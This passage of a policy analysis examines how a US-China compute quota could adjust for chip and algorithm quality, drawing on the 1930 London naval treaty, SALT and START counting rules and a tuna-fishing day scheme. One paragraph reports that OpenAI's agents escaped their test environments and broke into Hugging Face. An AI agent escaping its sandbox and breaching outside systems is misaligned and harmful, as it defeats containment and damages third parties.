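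Even the common unit was not used consistently. In 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their battle fleet in "legend tons" instead of standard tons. In standard tons the fleet came to about 604,000, 15% more than the Americans had expected, and the ratio between the three largest fleets was closer to 6:5:3.

The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, which were smaller, faster warships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. It limited only their size, to 10,000 tons, and their guns, to 8 inches. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and bases worldwide, so it wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns. The US had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns.

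A 1927 conference in Geneva failed over this difference. The American delegation proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the American and British navies. Britain asked for at least seventy ships. Hoover's *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930) put their total at about 450,000 tons, while Braisted put it at 600,000. Equal tonnage would not settle the dispute because the two navies wanted to use it for different ships.

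### The yardstick

In April 1929, soon after Herbert Hoover became president, the US ambassador Hugh Gibson told a League of Nations commission that the United States would consider estimating "equivalent naval values" from each ship's age, displacement and gun caliber. The next day Hoover told reporters that tonnage was only one of five or six factors and did not represent a ship's fighting strength (Hoover 1929, *The President's News Conference*). The idea became known as the yardstick. *Time* reported that the commission adjourned without debating it, and that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see the formula. But Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister that summer, was willing to negotiate on this basis.

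In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), a telegram of 11 July, Henry Stimson proposed only three factors: displacement, guns and age. He left out speed and armor because they were "entirely relative to the other factors", and did not expect "a mathematical nicety". A second State Department telegram that month made the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns the standard. Other cruisers would count for less if they were older or had smaller guns, much as a compute quota counts other chips as fractions of an H100.

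Hoover asked for figures from Hilary Jones, a retired admiral who had been a delegate at Geneva. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, gives the formula that Jones recommended:

E = D × A × G

E is a ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A the factor for age and G the factor for guns. A new ship has an A of 1.00 and loses 0.02 a year, so it keeps 60% of its value at the end of its twenty-year life. Braisted reports that Jones set G at 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. The standard cruiser is therefore worth 10,000 when new, while a ten-year-old, 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns is worth 7,000 × 0.80 × 0.96, or 5,376.

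Crews could load 6-inch guns by hand and fire them faster than 8-inch guns, which helps explain the small discount for 6-inch guns. Another American admiral, William Pratt, put the rates at nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch.

The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, thought the whole exercise unsound. It argued that a navy's strength depends on the tasks it gives to each class of ship, which no formula could include. If the president insisted on having a formula, the board preferred one without guns:

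E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K comes from a table the board supplied. A ship loses value slowly at first and faster later, and keeps half its value after twenty years. A twenty-year-old, 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns is worth 4,032 by Jones's formula and 3,500 by the board's. So two formulas from the same navy, both using easily observed features, differed by 15% on one ship.

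### Agreeing on the arithmetic but not on parity

By September 1929 Britain had lowered its demand to fifty cruisers totaling 339,000 tons. Hoover called the General Board to the White House on 11 September and asked its secretary to calculate how many American cruisers would equal them. The calculation, based on displacement and age, gave 21 heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, the ten light cruisers the US already had, and five new light cruisers. Also adjusting for guns reduced the number of new light cruisers from five to 4.5. The American fleet would total about 315,000 tons.

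According to Price, the navy secretary then asked the board to confirm that these figures represented parity. The admirals refused, saying they had agreed only that the president's sums were correct. By late that evening they had accepted 21 heavy cruisers and five new light ones. The episode is a warning for anyone designing a capability-adjusted quota, because everyone in the room could work the formula but they still didn't agree that the resulting fleets were equal.

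The result did not settle the matter with Britain. The conversion ratio between the American and British navies also depended on Japan, which would claim a fixed share of whatever the Americans got. MacDonald would therefore accept only 18 American heavy cruisers. If the Americans had 23, the number the board had first wanted, he expected Japan to claim 16, one more than Britain planned to have.

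The two governments also disagreed widely about how much a heavy cruiser was worth. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that MacDonald thought one was worth between 2.5 and 4.5 small cruisers. The table converts this estimate and three others into tons, assuming that the ships are the same age and that a small cruiser weighs 7,000 tons.

| Basis | Tons of light cruisers equal to one 10,000-ton heavy cruiser |
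|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor | 10,400 |
| The final treaty compared with the General Board's plan | 12,800 |
| Article 18 of the final treaty | 15,166 |
| MacDonald's estimate | 17,500–31,500 |

(The second figure comes from a statement in June 1930 by Hoover, who described the choice as 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers or 38,500 tons of light ones.)

Each side put a high value on the other's ships. MacDonald, whose navy relied on small cruisers, told the Americans that large ones were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". Jones had long championed the heavy cruiser for the US, but now warned against underrating Britain's light cruisers. Both had reasonable technical arguments, and Jones may have been right about the rate of fire. But a navy could also claim more ships for itself if its rival's ships appeared more valuable. States under a compute quota adjusted for quality would have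 the same motive to play up the quality of each other's algorithms.

Braisted adds that the Americans never told the British what values they were using. The British could see the fleets the Americans proposed but not the calculation behind them, which made it hard for the yardstick to become a common measure.

Hoover and Stimson had themselves begun to back away from the idea. Fanning writes that they feared a long technical argument and hoped for a simple agreement on parity instead. On 3 February 1930, at the London Naval Conference, the American and British delegates agreed that a yardstick was impossible. When Stimson remarked on its "futility" the next day, Jones replied that it had only been meant for particular building programs at a particular time. That may be the best defense of the yardstick, since it got the two governments talking again after Geneva, and they no longer needed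 a general rule once they were only three heavy cruisers apart.

### What survived in the London treaty

The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers into two groups at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches and gives each navy a separate total for each group. It contains no formula for fighting value.

| Limit in tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
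|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

A government could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, but no more than 10% of the limit for the category it was adding to. It also had to notify the other governments within a month of laying down or completing a ship, and give the ship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun. An attaché with a good view of the harbor could roughly check most of these details.

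The only explicit correction for quality is in Article 18. The US could build eighteen heavy cruisers, but it could replace any of the last three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers each.

The negotiators probably worked backward to this number from the total tonnage they wanted, rather than measuring fighting power. If the US gave up all three ships, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers, its basic 143,500 tons of light cruisers and another 45,498 tons of light cruisers from the exchange. That makes 338,998 tons, two short of the British limit. The exchange rate was 1.52 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser. Under Jones's gun factor, it would have been only 1.04.

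Hoover's account of the treaty supports this reading. He said the US would have 339,000 tons of cruisers if it chose the same types as Britain, and 323,000 tons if it built more of the large ones. Being able to trade tonnage for large cruisers let Hoover claim parity either way, without having to prove that the two fleets were equally strong.

Article 18 was probably a reduced version of an earlier proposal. In February 1930, Time reported Stimson's suggestion that each country have the option of "duplicating exactly the cruiser fleet of the other". The two sides would not need to agree what a heavy cruiser is worth, because whichever side thought the other had the better mix could copy it. The treaty gave this option only to the US, which could come down to fifteen heavy cruisers, like Britain, while Britain got no right to go up to eighteen. A compute agreement could give the option to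 both states if both were able to buy the same chips.

The categories also helped the US reach agreement with Japan, which wanted 70% of American strength. Japan's limits were 60% of the American ones in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100% in submarines, which gave it 69.8% of the American total. American officials could point to the 60% for heavy cruisers, and Japanese officials could point to the total. The US also agreed not to complete its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936. Until then, Japan's heavy cruiser limit would be 72% of the tonnage of the fifteen American ships.

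Critics noticed that much of this was presentation. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had already called the Anglo-American version of parity "a fiction", but said this didn't matter if states kept their promise to renounce war. The General Board was more concerned, and every member testified against the treaty in the Senate.

The treaty still took effect for its three main parties, but France and Italy did not accept the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. An escape clause let a party raise its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it, and the other parties could then raise theirs in proportion. The cruiser limits were due to expire at the end of 1936, and naval arms control collapsed in the following years.

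### Unequal numbers of missiles

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the first US-Soviet limit on long-range nuclear missiles, gave the Soviet Union the larger quota. It froze each side's launchers for land-based missiles at the number it had or was building, which the US counted as 1,054 for itself and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also allowed the US up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each side could reach its maximum only by retiring older launchers.

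American officials defended the difference partly as a correction for quality, though the agreement did not explain it that way. The US had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, and the Soviet Union had not. One American submarine with sixteen Poseidon missiles could carry about 160 warheads, but it counted as sixteen launchers under the agreement. The US also had many more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

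Senator Henry Jackson still objected to the numbers. In September 1972 Congress approved the agreement with his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the US to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Members of Congress could easily explain to voters that 1,618 is more than 1,054, but it was harder to explain why an American missile was worth more than a Soviet one and how long that would last.

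Jackson had a point about time. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973, a year into the five-year agreement. Its missiles were generally larger than American ones, so each could eventually carry more warheads. Its larger quota had been justified partly by its lack of MIRVs, but it would then have had both. A state given extra chips to offset its weak algorithms would be in the same position if better algorithms leaked to it.

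At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits. Each side could have a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missile launchers with MIRVs. The total included bombers, and MIRVs had a separate cap, so the equal limits accounted for the two main American advantages. The limits did not account for the greater size of Soviet missiles, and critics including Jackson also thought they were too high.

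Negotiators then had to decide which missiles counted as having MIRVs, since nobody can see inside a closed silo. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that built on Vladivostok but never entered into force, counted missiles by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted against the MIRV limit, even if some of the missiles carried a single warhead. Each side could observe the other's test flights, so applying the rule did not require knowing what each missile carried.

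### How START counted bombers

The START treaty of 1991 went further by counting each bomber as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of its actual load. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but crews can load or unload a bomber in hours, so a count of actual loads could be out of date the next day. The US and the Soviet Union also agreed to fixed numbers because bombers are slower than missiles and have to get past air defenses, which the treaty did not limit.

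| Type of bomber | Warheads counted | Most it could carry under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| US, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 150) | 10 | 20 cruise missiles |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 180) | 8 | 16 cruise missiles |
| Either side's, with only bombs and short-range missiles | 1 | No separate limit |

A full American allowance of 150 cruise-missile bombers counted as 1,500 warheads but could carry 3,000, and the Soviet allowance of 180 counted as 1,440 but could carry 2,880. The rates per bomber differed, but both gave a discount of half. Each bomber beyond the allowance counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry, which capped the discount.

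This did correct for quality, and the correction lasted. New START followed in 2010 and simplified the rule further, counting every heavy bomber as one warhead even though some could carry up to twenty. This was convenient but clearly inaccurate. The parties accepted it because they could count bombers reliably and had a good idea of what the other side's could carry.

### Fishing days and better boats

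Eight Pacific island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, run a fishing quota that adjusts for equipment. Their Vessel Day Scheme limits how many days tuna boats may fish in their waters, and the states sell those days to fishing companies. Larger boats catch more, so longer boats use up more of the quota for each day they fish.

| Length of boat | Days charged per day of fishing |
|---|---|
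| Under 50 meters | 0.5 |
| 50 to 80 meters | 1 |
| Over 80 meters | 1.5 |

A company with a quota of 300 days could run a 60-meter boat for 300 days or a 90-meter boat for 200. The correction is crude, because a day of fishing with a 79-meter boat uses as much quota as a day with a 53-meter one and a third less than a day with an 81-meter one, though the 79-meter boat probably fishes much more like the 81-meter one. It also gives owners a reason to build boats just under 80 meters. But a boat's length is easy to measure and doesn't change between inspections.

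Better equipment is the harder problem. Within each size class, an owner can improve sonar, nets, navigation or the floating devices that attract tuna, and catch more per day without using more quota. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep. Robins, Wang and Die measured part of it in Australia's northern prawn fishery in 1998. Boats with satellite navigation and a plotter had about 7% more fishing power than boats without them, and about 12% more after three years, as skippers learned to use the equipment.

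*On the Creeping Increase of Vessels' Fishing Power* (Palomares and Pauly, 2019) reviewed estimates from many fisheries and found that fishing power typically grows by 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, a limit of 45,000 days would allow as much fishing after ten years as about 60,000 days do now. Regulators can offset this by cutting the number of days by about 3% a year. Fishing companies won't like the cuts, but fishing power grows slowly enough for regulators to study the change before they act.

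Technological creep loosens the whole limit, but the vessel-length rates need to change only if some boats improve faster than others. The same is true of progress in algorithms.

### Which of these corrections could work for compute

The corrections that states accepted had quite a lot in common.

| Agreement | Difference in quality | Correction | What the other parties could see |
|---|---|---|---|
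| London, 1930 | Heavy and light cruisers | 15,166 tons for each of three ships | Gun caliber and size |
| SALT I, 1972 | Warheads per missile, bombers | Unequal totals, with no stated ratio | Launchers, but not warheads |
| START, 1991 | Bomber loads | Fixed count for each type of bomber | Number and type of bombers |
| Vessel Day Scheme | Size of boat | Three fixed rates | Length |

Three of the four cases used a handful of categories and a rate that stayed the same until the parties renegotiated it. SALT I had no stated rate, and the next accord abandoned its unequal totals. Governments seem to find a correction easier to defend when it is in the counting rules and the headline numbers are equal. One case is thin evidence for this, but Hoover and MacDonald also took trouble to make their cruiser totals match. A treaty that gave the US and China 100,000 "adjusted H100-equivalents" each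 would probably get through a legislature more easily than one that gave them 100,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents, even if both allowed the same chips.

A correction for chips could follow these precedents fairly closely. A chip's type and rated speed are as easy to establish as a gun's caliber, and the AI Diffusion Rule already counted chips by their published specifications. Negotiators could list each type at a fixed rate, as START did for bombers, and accept that the rate would be wrong for some uses. Separate limits for training and inference would be harder, because an owner can switch a chip from inference to training by changing the software. Turning a cruiser with 6-inch guns into a heavy cruiser required a refit that outsiders might notice.

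The precedents are much less encouraging for algorithms. None of the four agreements tried to measure the skill of a crew, the quality of a navy's tactics or the judgment of a fishing captain. They also left out some obvious advantages. Britain had a worldwide network of bases and five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion to cruisers as the US. The General Board complained about both for years, but no formula, not even Jones's, included a coefficient for either.

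The other difference is that algorithms change much faster. Over six years, a cruiser would lose 12% of its value on Jones's scale, and a fishing fleet improving at 3% a year would gain 19%. Algorithms that improved sixfold a year would become about 47,000 times as efficient. The EU's emissions benchmarks, which regulators revise only every few years, track far slower change. The gap between two states would change less than the total improvement, but if one state's lag in algorithms shrank from seven months to three, the correct adjustment factor would still fall by more than 40%.

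Naval rivals also had plenty of warning. The schedule in Article 18 allowed about three years between laying down a heavy cruiser and completing it, and the treaty required notice of both events. Rivals would get no such warning of a stolen training method.

Under START, the US and the Soviet Union could agree to count ten warheads for each US bomber and eight for each Soviet one because each side knew roughly what the other's bombers could carry, and the treaty capped the actual load at twice the counted number. Negotiators could similarly give each state a fixed algorithm factor based on its best public model, and stop arguing about what its developers really know. But nobody can set a similar maximum for how much a developer will get out of a chip.

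## Could the United States and China agree on adjusted quotas?

The United States and China probably won't agree on adjusted quotas soon, and if they do, probably not by using a formula. No compute quota is under negotiation. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so even equal quotas would be a huge concession by the US. Fully adjusting those quotas for China's weaker chips and algorithms could allow China more H100-equivalents than the US. If the two governments ever agree on limits, they seem more likely to choose a ceiling on what models can do, or unequal totals that expire quickly, than quotas adjusted by measurement.

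### The talks and the export controls

Interest in slowing AI grew after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Parrack, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for slower development at the frontier.

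The US government was less enthusiastic. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, said that the US couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The talks have been about subjects other than compute quotas. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips in Beijing in May, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

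In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety risks. Neither government has publicly mentioned a limit on compute. The presidents are expected to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

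Meanwhile, the US has tightened its export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued the remote access rule described earlier. According to Rhodium Group, the rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent US chips in overseas data centers, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that China can buy.

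In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that Xi and Trump were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but might cooperate on narrower risks, which has been about right so far.

### What the US would give up

Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because its lead in compute matters more than its lead in research. The US is only a few months ahead in research but several years ahead in compute. It has about nine times as much compute as China, though a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

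More compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks, so Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good models. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a company needs four times the compute to double its speed.

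On these estimates, the US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or running AI for customers. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, so the US could deploy 17 times as much AI.

This argument supports limiting how the US uses its compute, but it counts against limiting how much the US owns, because equal quotas would eliminate the ninefold lead that makes it seem able to slow down without falling behind. American companies' lead over Chinese companies is also less secure than the national lead. Parrack recognizes that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, which could shrink the ratio of 3.5 or even reverse it.

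Anthropic takes a stricter position, which Rhodium Group summarizes as the view that the US can safely slow its own development only if export controls slow China's at the same time. People who hold this view would be unlikely to accept a quota that let China have more chips than it could otherwise get.

### What China has asked for

Goldstein and Salib predict that China will refuse permanent second place. Chinese officials' statements are consistent with that prediction, though nobody has yet offered China a quota. Xi told Trump in September that both countries had strong AI capabilities and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

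Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as a list of China's conditions. CCTV wrote that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and that the US should first prove that any rules worked on its own companies. It singled out Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress argues that the US has largely met the condition about its own companies. The government had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but had not restricted Chinese open-weight models.

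The condition about competition is harder for an adjusted quota to meet. States compete on chips and training methods, so China might consider a correction for them outside the scope of a security negotiation. Chinese negotiators could reply that the US made chips a security issue when it restricted their export, but they would find it harder to say the same about algorithms.

Chinese scholars have sounded fairly positive about the talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic, though it also describes competition as intensifying. In private, at least one person in Beijing was more suspicious. When a Townhall columnist reminded this counterpart how long the US and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did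 not end well for the Soviet Union" (*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

American analysts disagree about whether China would keep a serious commitment. A former State Department expert on arms control with Russia writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China's willingness is low. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest might be enough, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably fears an American company's model more than a Chinese one. Both arguments rest on guesses about motives, and China has not yet been asked in the talks to give up anything important.

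### The compute gap without a deal

Each government would compare a proposed quota with the compute it expects to have if the talks fail. Rhodium Group's scenarios give a range of possible outcomes, comparing the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The scenarios differ in how strictly the US enforces its controls and how quickly China expands its own chip production.

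| US policy | US-China compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent compute through US cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict: tight limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Rhodium Group expects a middle path because of turnover among White House advisers and worries about Chinese retaliation. The gap does not close by 2030 in any scenario. Equal quotas would therefore benefit China greatly and require the US to give up a lead of at least threefold.

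The two governments could also disagree about which column applies. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American negotiator who believed this and expected strict controls would foresee a lead of 17 to 1. A Chinese negotiator who expected the same controls but trusted Huawei's plans would foresee a lead of 5 to 1. Both would then consider a quota ratio of 10 to 1 worse than waiting, and would need to value safety quite highly to sign.

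If the United States and China were each pessimistic about their own side, the same quota ratio would look good to both. The chance of a deal therefore depends as much on each side's confidence as on the real gap between them, and officials rarely sound pessimistic about their own industries.

Goldstein and Salib want the US to change China's expectations by threatening to "throttle" it. The US would presumably threaten to restrict China's access to compute further, and drop the threat if China agreed that both countries would slow down. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, moving from the transactional policy to the strict one widens the 2030 gap from 5 to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from 3 to 5 if it grows quickly. The threat therefore weakens as Huawei and its suppliers improve.

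The threat also works only if the US would relax the controls in return for a deal. American hawks want strict controls with or without a deal, and the November rule has already imposed some. If China expects the controls to stay even if it signs, it gains nothing by signing. Threats may also strengthen the case in Beijing for self-reliance, which would make later threats less effective.

### Which correction could each side accept?

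A list of chip weights is the easiest correction to negotiate, but it's unclear which side would want it. China would favor weights based on large training runs, where its chips do worst and so would count for less, while the US would favor weights based on inference, where Ascends do much better than you would expect from their rated speed. As calculated earlier, a weight based on how developers spend their compute might reduce the number of Ascends China could own. The two sides could probably settle on rated speed, since neither would have to concede anything about real performance.

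The two countries would also have to agree on which chips to count. China might have to declare smuggled chips, which would confirm that its companies had evaded US controls. If it left them out, its declared stock would be too low, and inspectors might later find the missing chips. Rented chips are also hard to assign, because a chip in Malaysia may belong to an American company and serve a Chinese one. Negotiators could count it toward the owner's country, the user's country or the host country, and each choice would give a different ratio.

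An algorithm factor is much less likely. To get a large one, China would have to argue that its researchers were far behind, which contradicts Xi's claim that both countries are strong. The US would have to let inspectors see methods that its companies keep secret. The Trump administration also accuses Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs. If American negotiators believe that, they will suspect that any gap in algorithms is smaller than it looks, or that China could close it by using American models.

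Unequal totals without a formula would be simpler. The two governments could agree, for example, on five H100-equivalents for the US to every one for China, without explaining how much of the difference reflected existing holdings, chip quality or bargaining power. The naval and missile talks described above relied on this kind of compromise. It would suit the US, whose legislators could see that the American number was larger. But that visible gap would be a drawback for China, because the agreement would formally place it second.

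### The cost of pleading weakness

A state that admits its technology is poor may earn a larger quota, but it also hurts itself. If China proved that it needed nine Huawei Ascend chips to match one Nvidia B300 in training, American supporters of export controls would cite the figure to argue that the controls were working. Huawei's customers might cite it too, and Chinese developers who had been told to buy domestic chips would have a new reason to resist.

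The admission would also weaken China's position in the rest of the negotiation. If China trains models slowly, it has less to offer by agreeing to slow down, and the US can more easily wait if the talks stall. China would be asking for extra chips while showing that the US could get most of what it wanted without a deal.

American officials have the opposite problem. They say that Chinese chips are many years behind, which supports confidence in the export controls but is also the best argument for giving China a larger quota. To resist that adjustment, they would have to argue that Huawei's chips are better than they have said. In both countries, the claims that help officials at home would weaken their position in a negotiation over quota weights.

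Governments can partly avoid this problem by keeping the calculation secret and publishing only the final numbers. But each legislature would want to know why the other country had received more of something. Secrecy also wouldn't hide a country's weakness from the other side's negotiators, whose knowledge of it matters most for bargaining power.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

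Dean and Larsen propose that companies cap the share of compute they use to make models more capable. If the American and Chinese governments both adopted this cap for each developer, they could reach an agreement without comparing the two countries, and China wouldn't have to show that its chips were weak.

The rule would preserve the inequality between countries, as it does between companies. The table shows two developers whose total compute is in Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1. It uses the shares from Dean and Larsen's example, 66% and 20%, and its speeds are estimates from the square-root rule.

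| Limit on capabilities research | Research compute, US developer | Research compute, Chinese developer | US research speed relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (66% each) | 231 | 66 | 1.9× |
| 20% for both | 70 | 20 | 1.9× |
| 20% for the US developer only | 70 | 66 | about equal |

If both follow the rule, each does research at a little over half its previous speed, and the American developer stays 1.9 times as fast. China would still fall behind, but more slowly. If only the American developer follows it, the two do research at about the same speed. This supports Parrack's claim that the US could slow down alone without immediately losing, but only if Chinese developers don't pool their compute and the American developer starts with models and methods as good as theirs.

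Checking a share is also harder than counting chips. Companies would have to classify every job in their logs as capabilities research or something else. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, testing new algorithms, preparing data, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Dean and Larsen accept that the boundary is hard to define. An outside auditor would check the published totals, and each company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless.

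Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company might move research to computers outside the log, or label it as safety work. They believe extra auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under serious pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer limited to 20% could use 26%, almost a third more than allowed. The error could be larger between rival states, because a government can help its developers hide work and refuse auditors entry.

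Distillation creates another gap. If a Chinese developer trained its model on the answers of an American company's model, the American company would log the compute that produced those answers as serving customers, and the Chinese developer's research total would stay low. Dean and Larsen ask companies to record which customer-serving compute feeds back into their own training, but the American company can't record what a foreign customer does with the answers.

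### A common ceiling on capabilities

A common ceiling would bar both countries from developing models above an agreed level of capability, however many chips they owned. Like the loss limits discussed earlier, it would not require chip weights or algorithm factors, but negotiators would still have to agree on how to measure capability.

A capability ceiling may be the easiest limit to reconcile with what China has already said. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which is also based on what models can do. A ceiling set above the best Chinese models would restrict American companies first, partly meeting CCTV's demand that rules apply to them. Chinese developers could then reach the same level some months later, so China would not be permanently second in model quality.

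China would still have far fewer AI workers, since the US could run roughly nine times as many. Parrack considers this advantage more important than a short lead in research, which suggests that the US would lose relatively little by accepting a ceiling. For the same reason, China might decide that equal models would not give it equal power. It could then ask for an inference quota too, which would reopen the argument about chip weights.

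American hawks would object for a different reason. According to Rhodium Group, they believe the US has limited time to turn its compute lead into an advantage in AI that improves itself. A compute ceiling would, by design, stop the US from doing so. People who expect the frontrunner to gain a decisive lead would find this much harder to accept than people who expect the effects to arrive gradually.

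Even with political support, the two sides would have to agree on which capabilities were dangerous. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. The two sides would probably find it easier to agree first on a narrow, concrete ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, than on a general score.

### Banning research into efficiency

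If the restrictions on algorithm research in MIRI's draft treaty worked perfectly, nobody would need to keep updating an algorithm factor. But the restrictions would freeze the existing gap and leave China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. A ban on publishing new methods would also remove the easiest way for a lagging developer to catch up.

The ban might also hurt China more because its developers have fewer chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different priorities of Chinese developers partly to the constraints on their industry. A developer that can't buy enough chips has to get more from the ones it has, and a ban on efficiency research would take away that option while its rival kept more chips.

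Drafters would have to decide whether work on chip software counts as efficiency research. A ban on work like the Shenzhen engineers' tuning would leave China using its chips inefficiently, but if the work were allowed, the hardware gap would keep changing.

Enforcement is the most serious problem. Barnett estimates that about half of recent innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that a small group could break the ban without using a suspicious amount of hardware. If secret research continued after open research stopped, the state better at hiding it would gain an advantage that nobody could measure.

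### Selling or renting chips to China

If China were allowed to fill an equal quota with Nvidia chips, as suggested earlier, only the gap in algorithms would remain. The current limit on sales would leave a gap in chips as well, because the H200 is from an older generation than the chips American companies are buying.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the US sell chips to China while keeping a fixed advantage in compute, and tie the quality of the exported chips to the performance of China's own. China would get better hardware as its industry improved, but it would never catch up through purchases. These sales would be some compensation for accepting a quota, but they would not address China's objection to being in second place.

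China may not want the chips. AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, which would be over twice Huawei's expected 2026 output in H100-equivalents. But in November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders" and blamed Chinese policy, as Lutnick had. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) had already argued that China didn't want what the US was offering. Both accounts may be true, because developers want the best chips they can get and their government wants them to buy Chinese ones. An offer of chips would then appeal to Moonshot and DeepSeek but not to the government, which would have to agree to the quotas.

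If China rented compute and then broke the agreement, American cloud companies could cut off its access overnight, whereas they couldn't take back chips already in Chinese data centers. Chinese firms would rent compute in roughly this way in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario. China would get more compute but would depend on its rival for it, and the November rule moves US policy away from this arrangement.

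### Short agreements

The governments could also accept an imperfect ratio for a short time. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the ratio goes from 12:1 in 2027 to either 17:1 or 5:1 in 2030, a rise of about 12% a year or a fall of about 25% a year. A three-year quota set at 12:1 could therefore end up far from the ratio that would have existed without it, while a one-year quota would probably be off by a quarter or less.

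A short agreement also lets China respond to critics who say it has accepted second place, since it can demand a better ratio next time. It limits the harm to the US if Chinese algorithms improve faster than expected. A short term doesn't reduce the inequality while the agreement lasts, but neither side has to defend that inequality as permanent.

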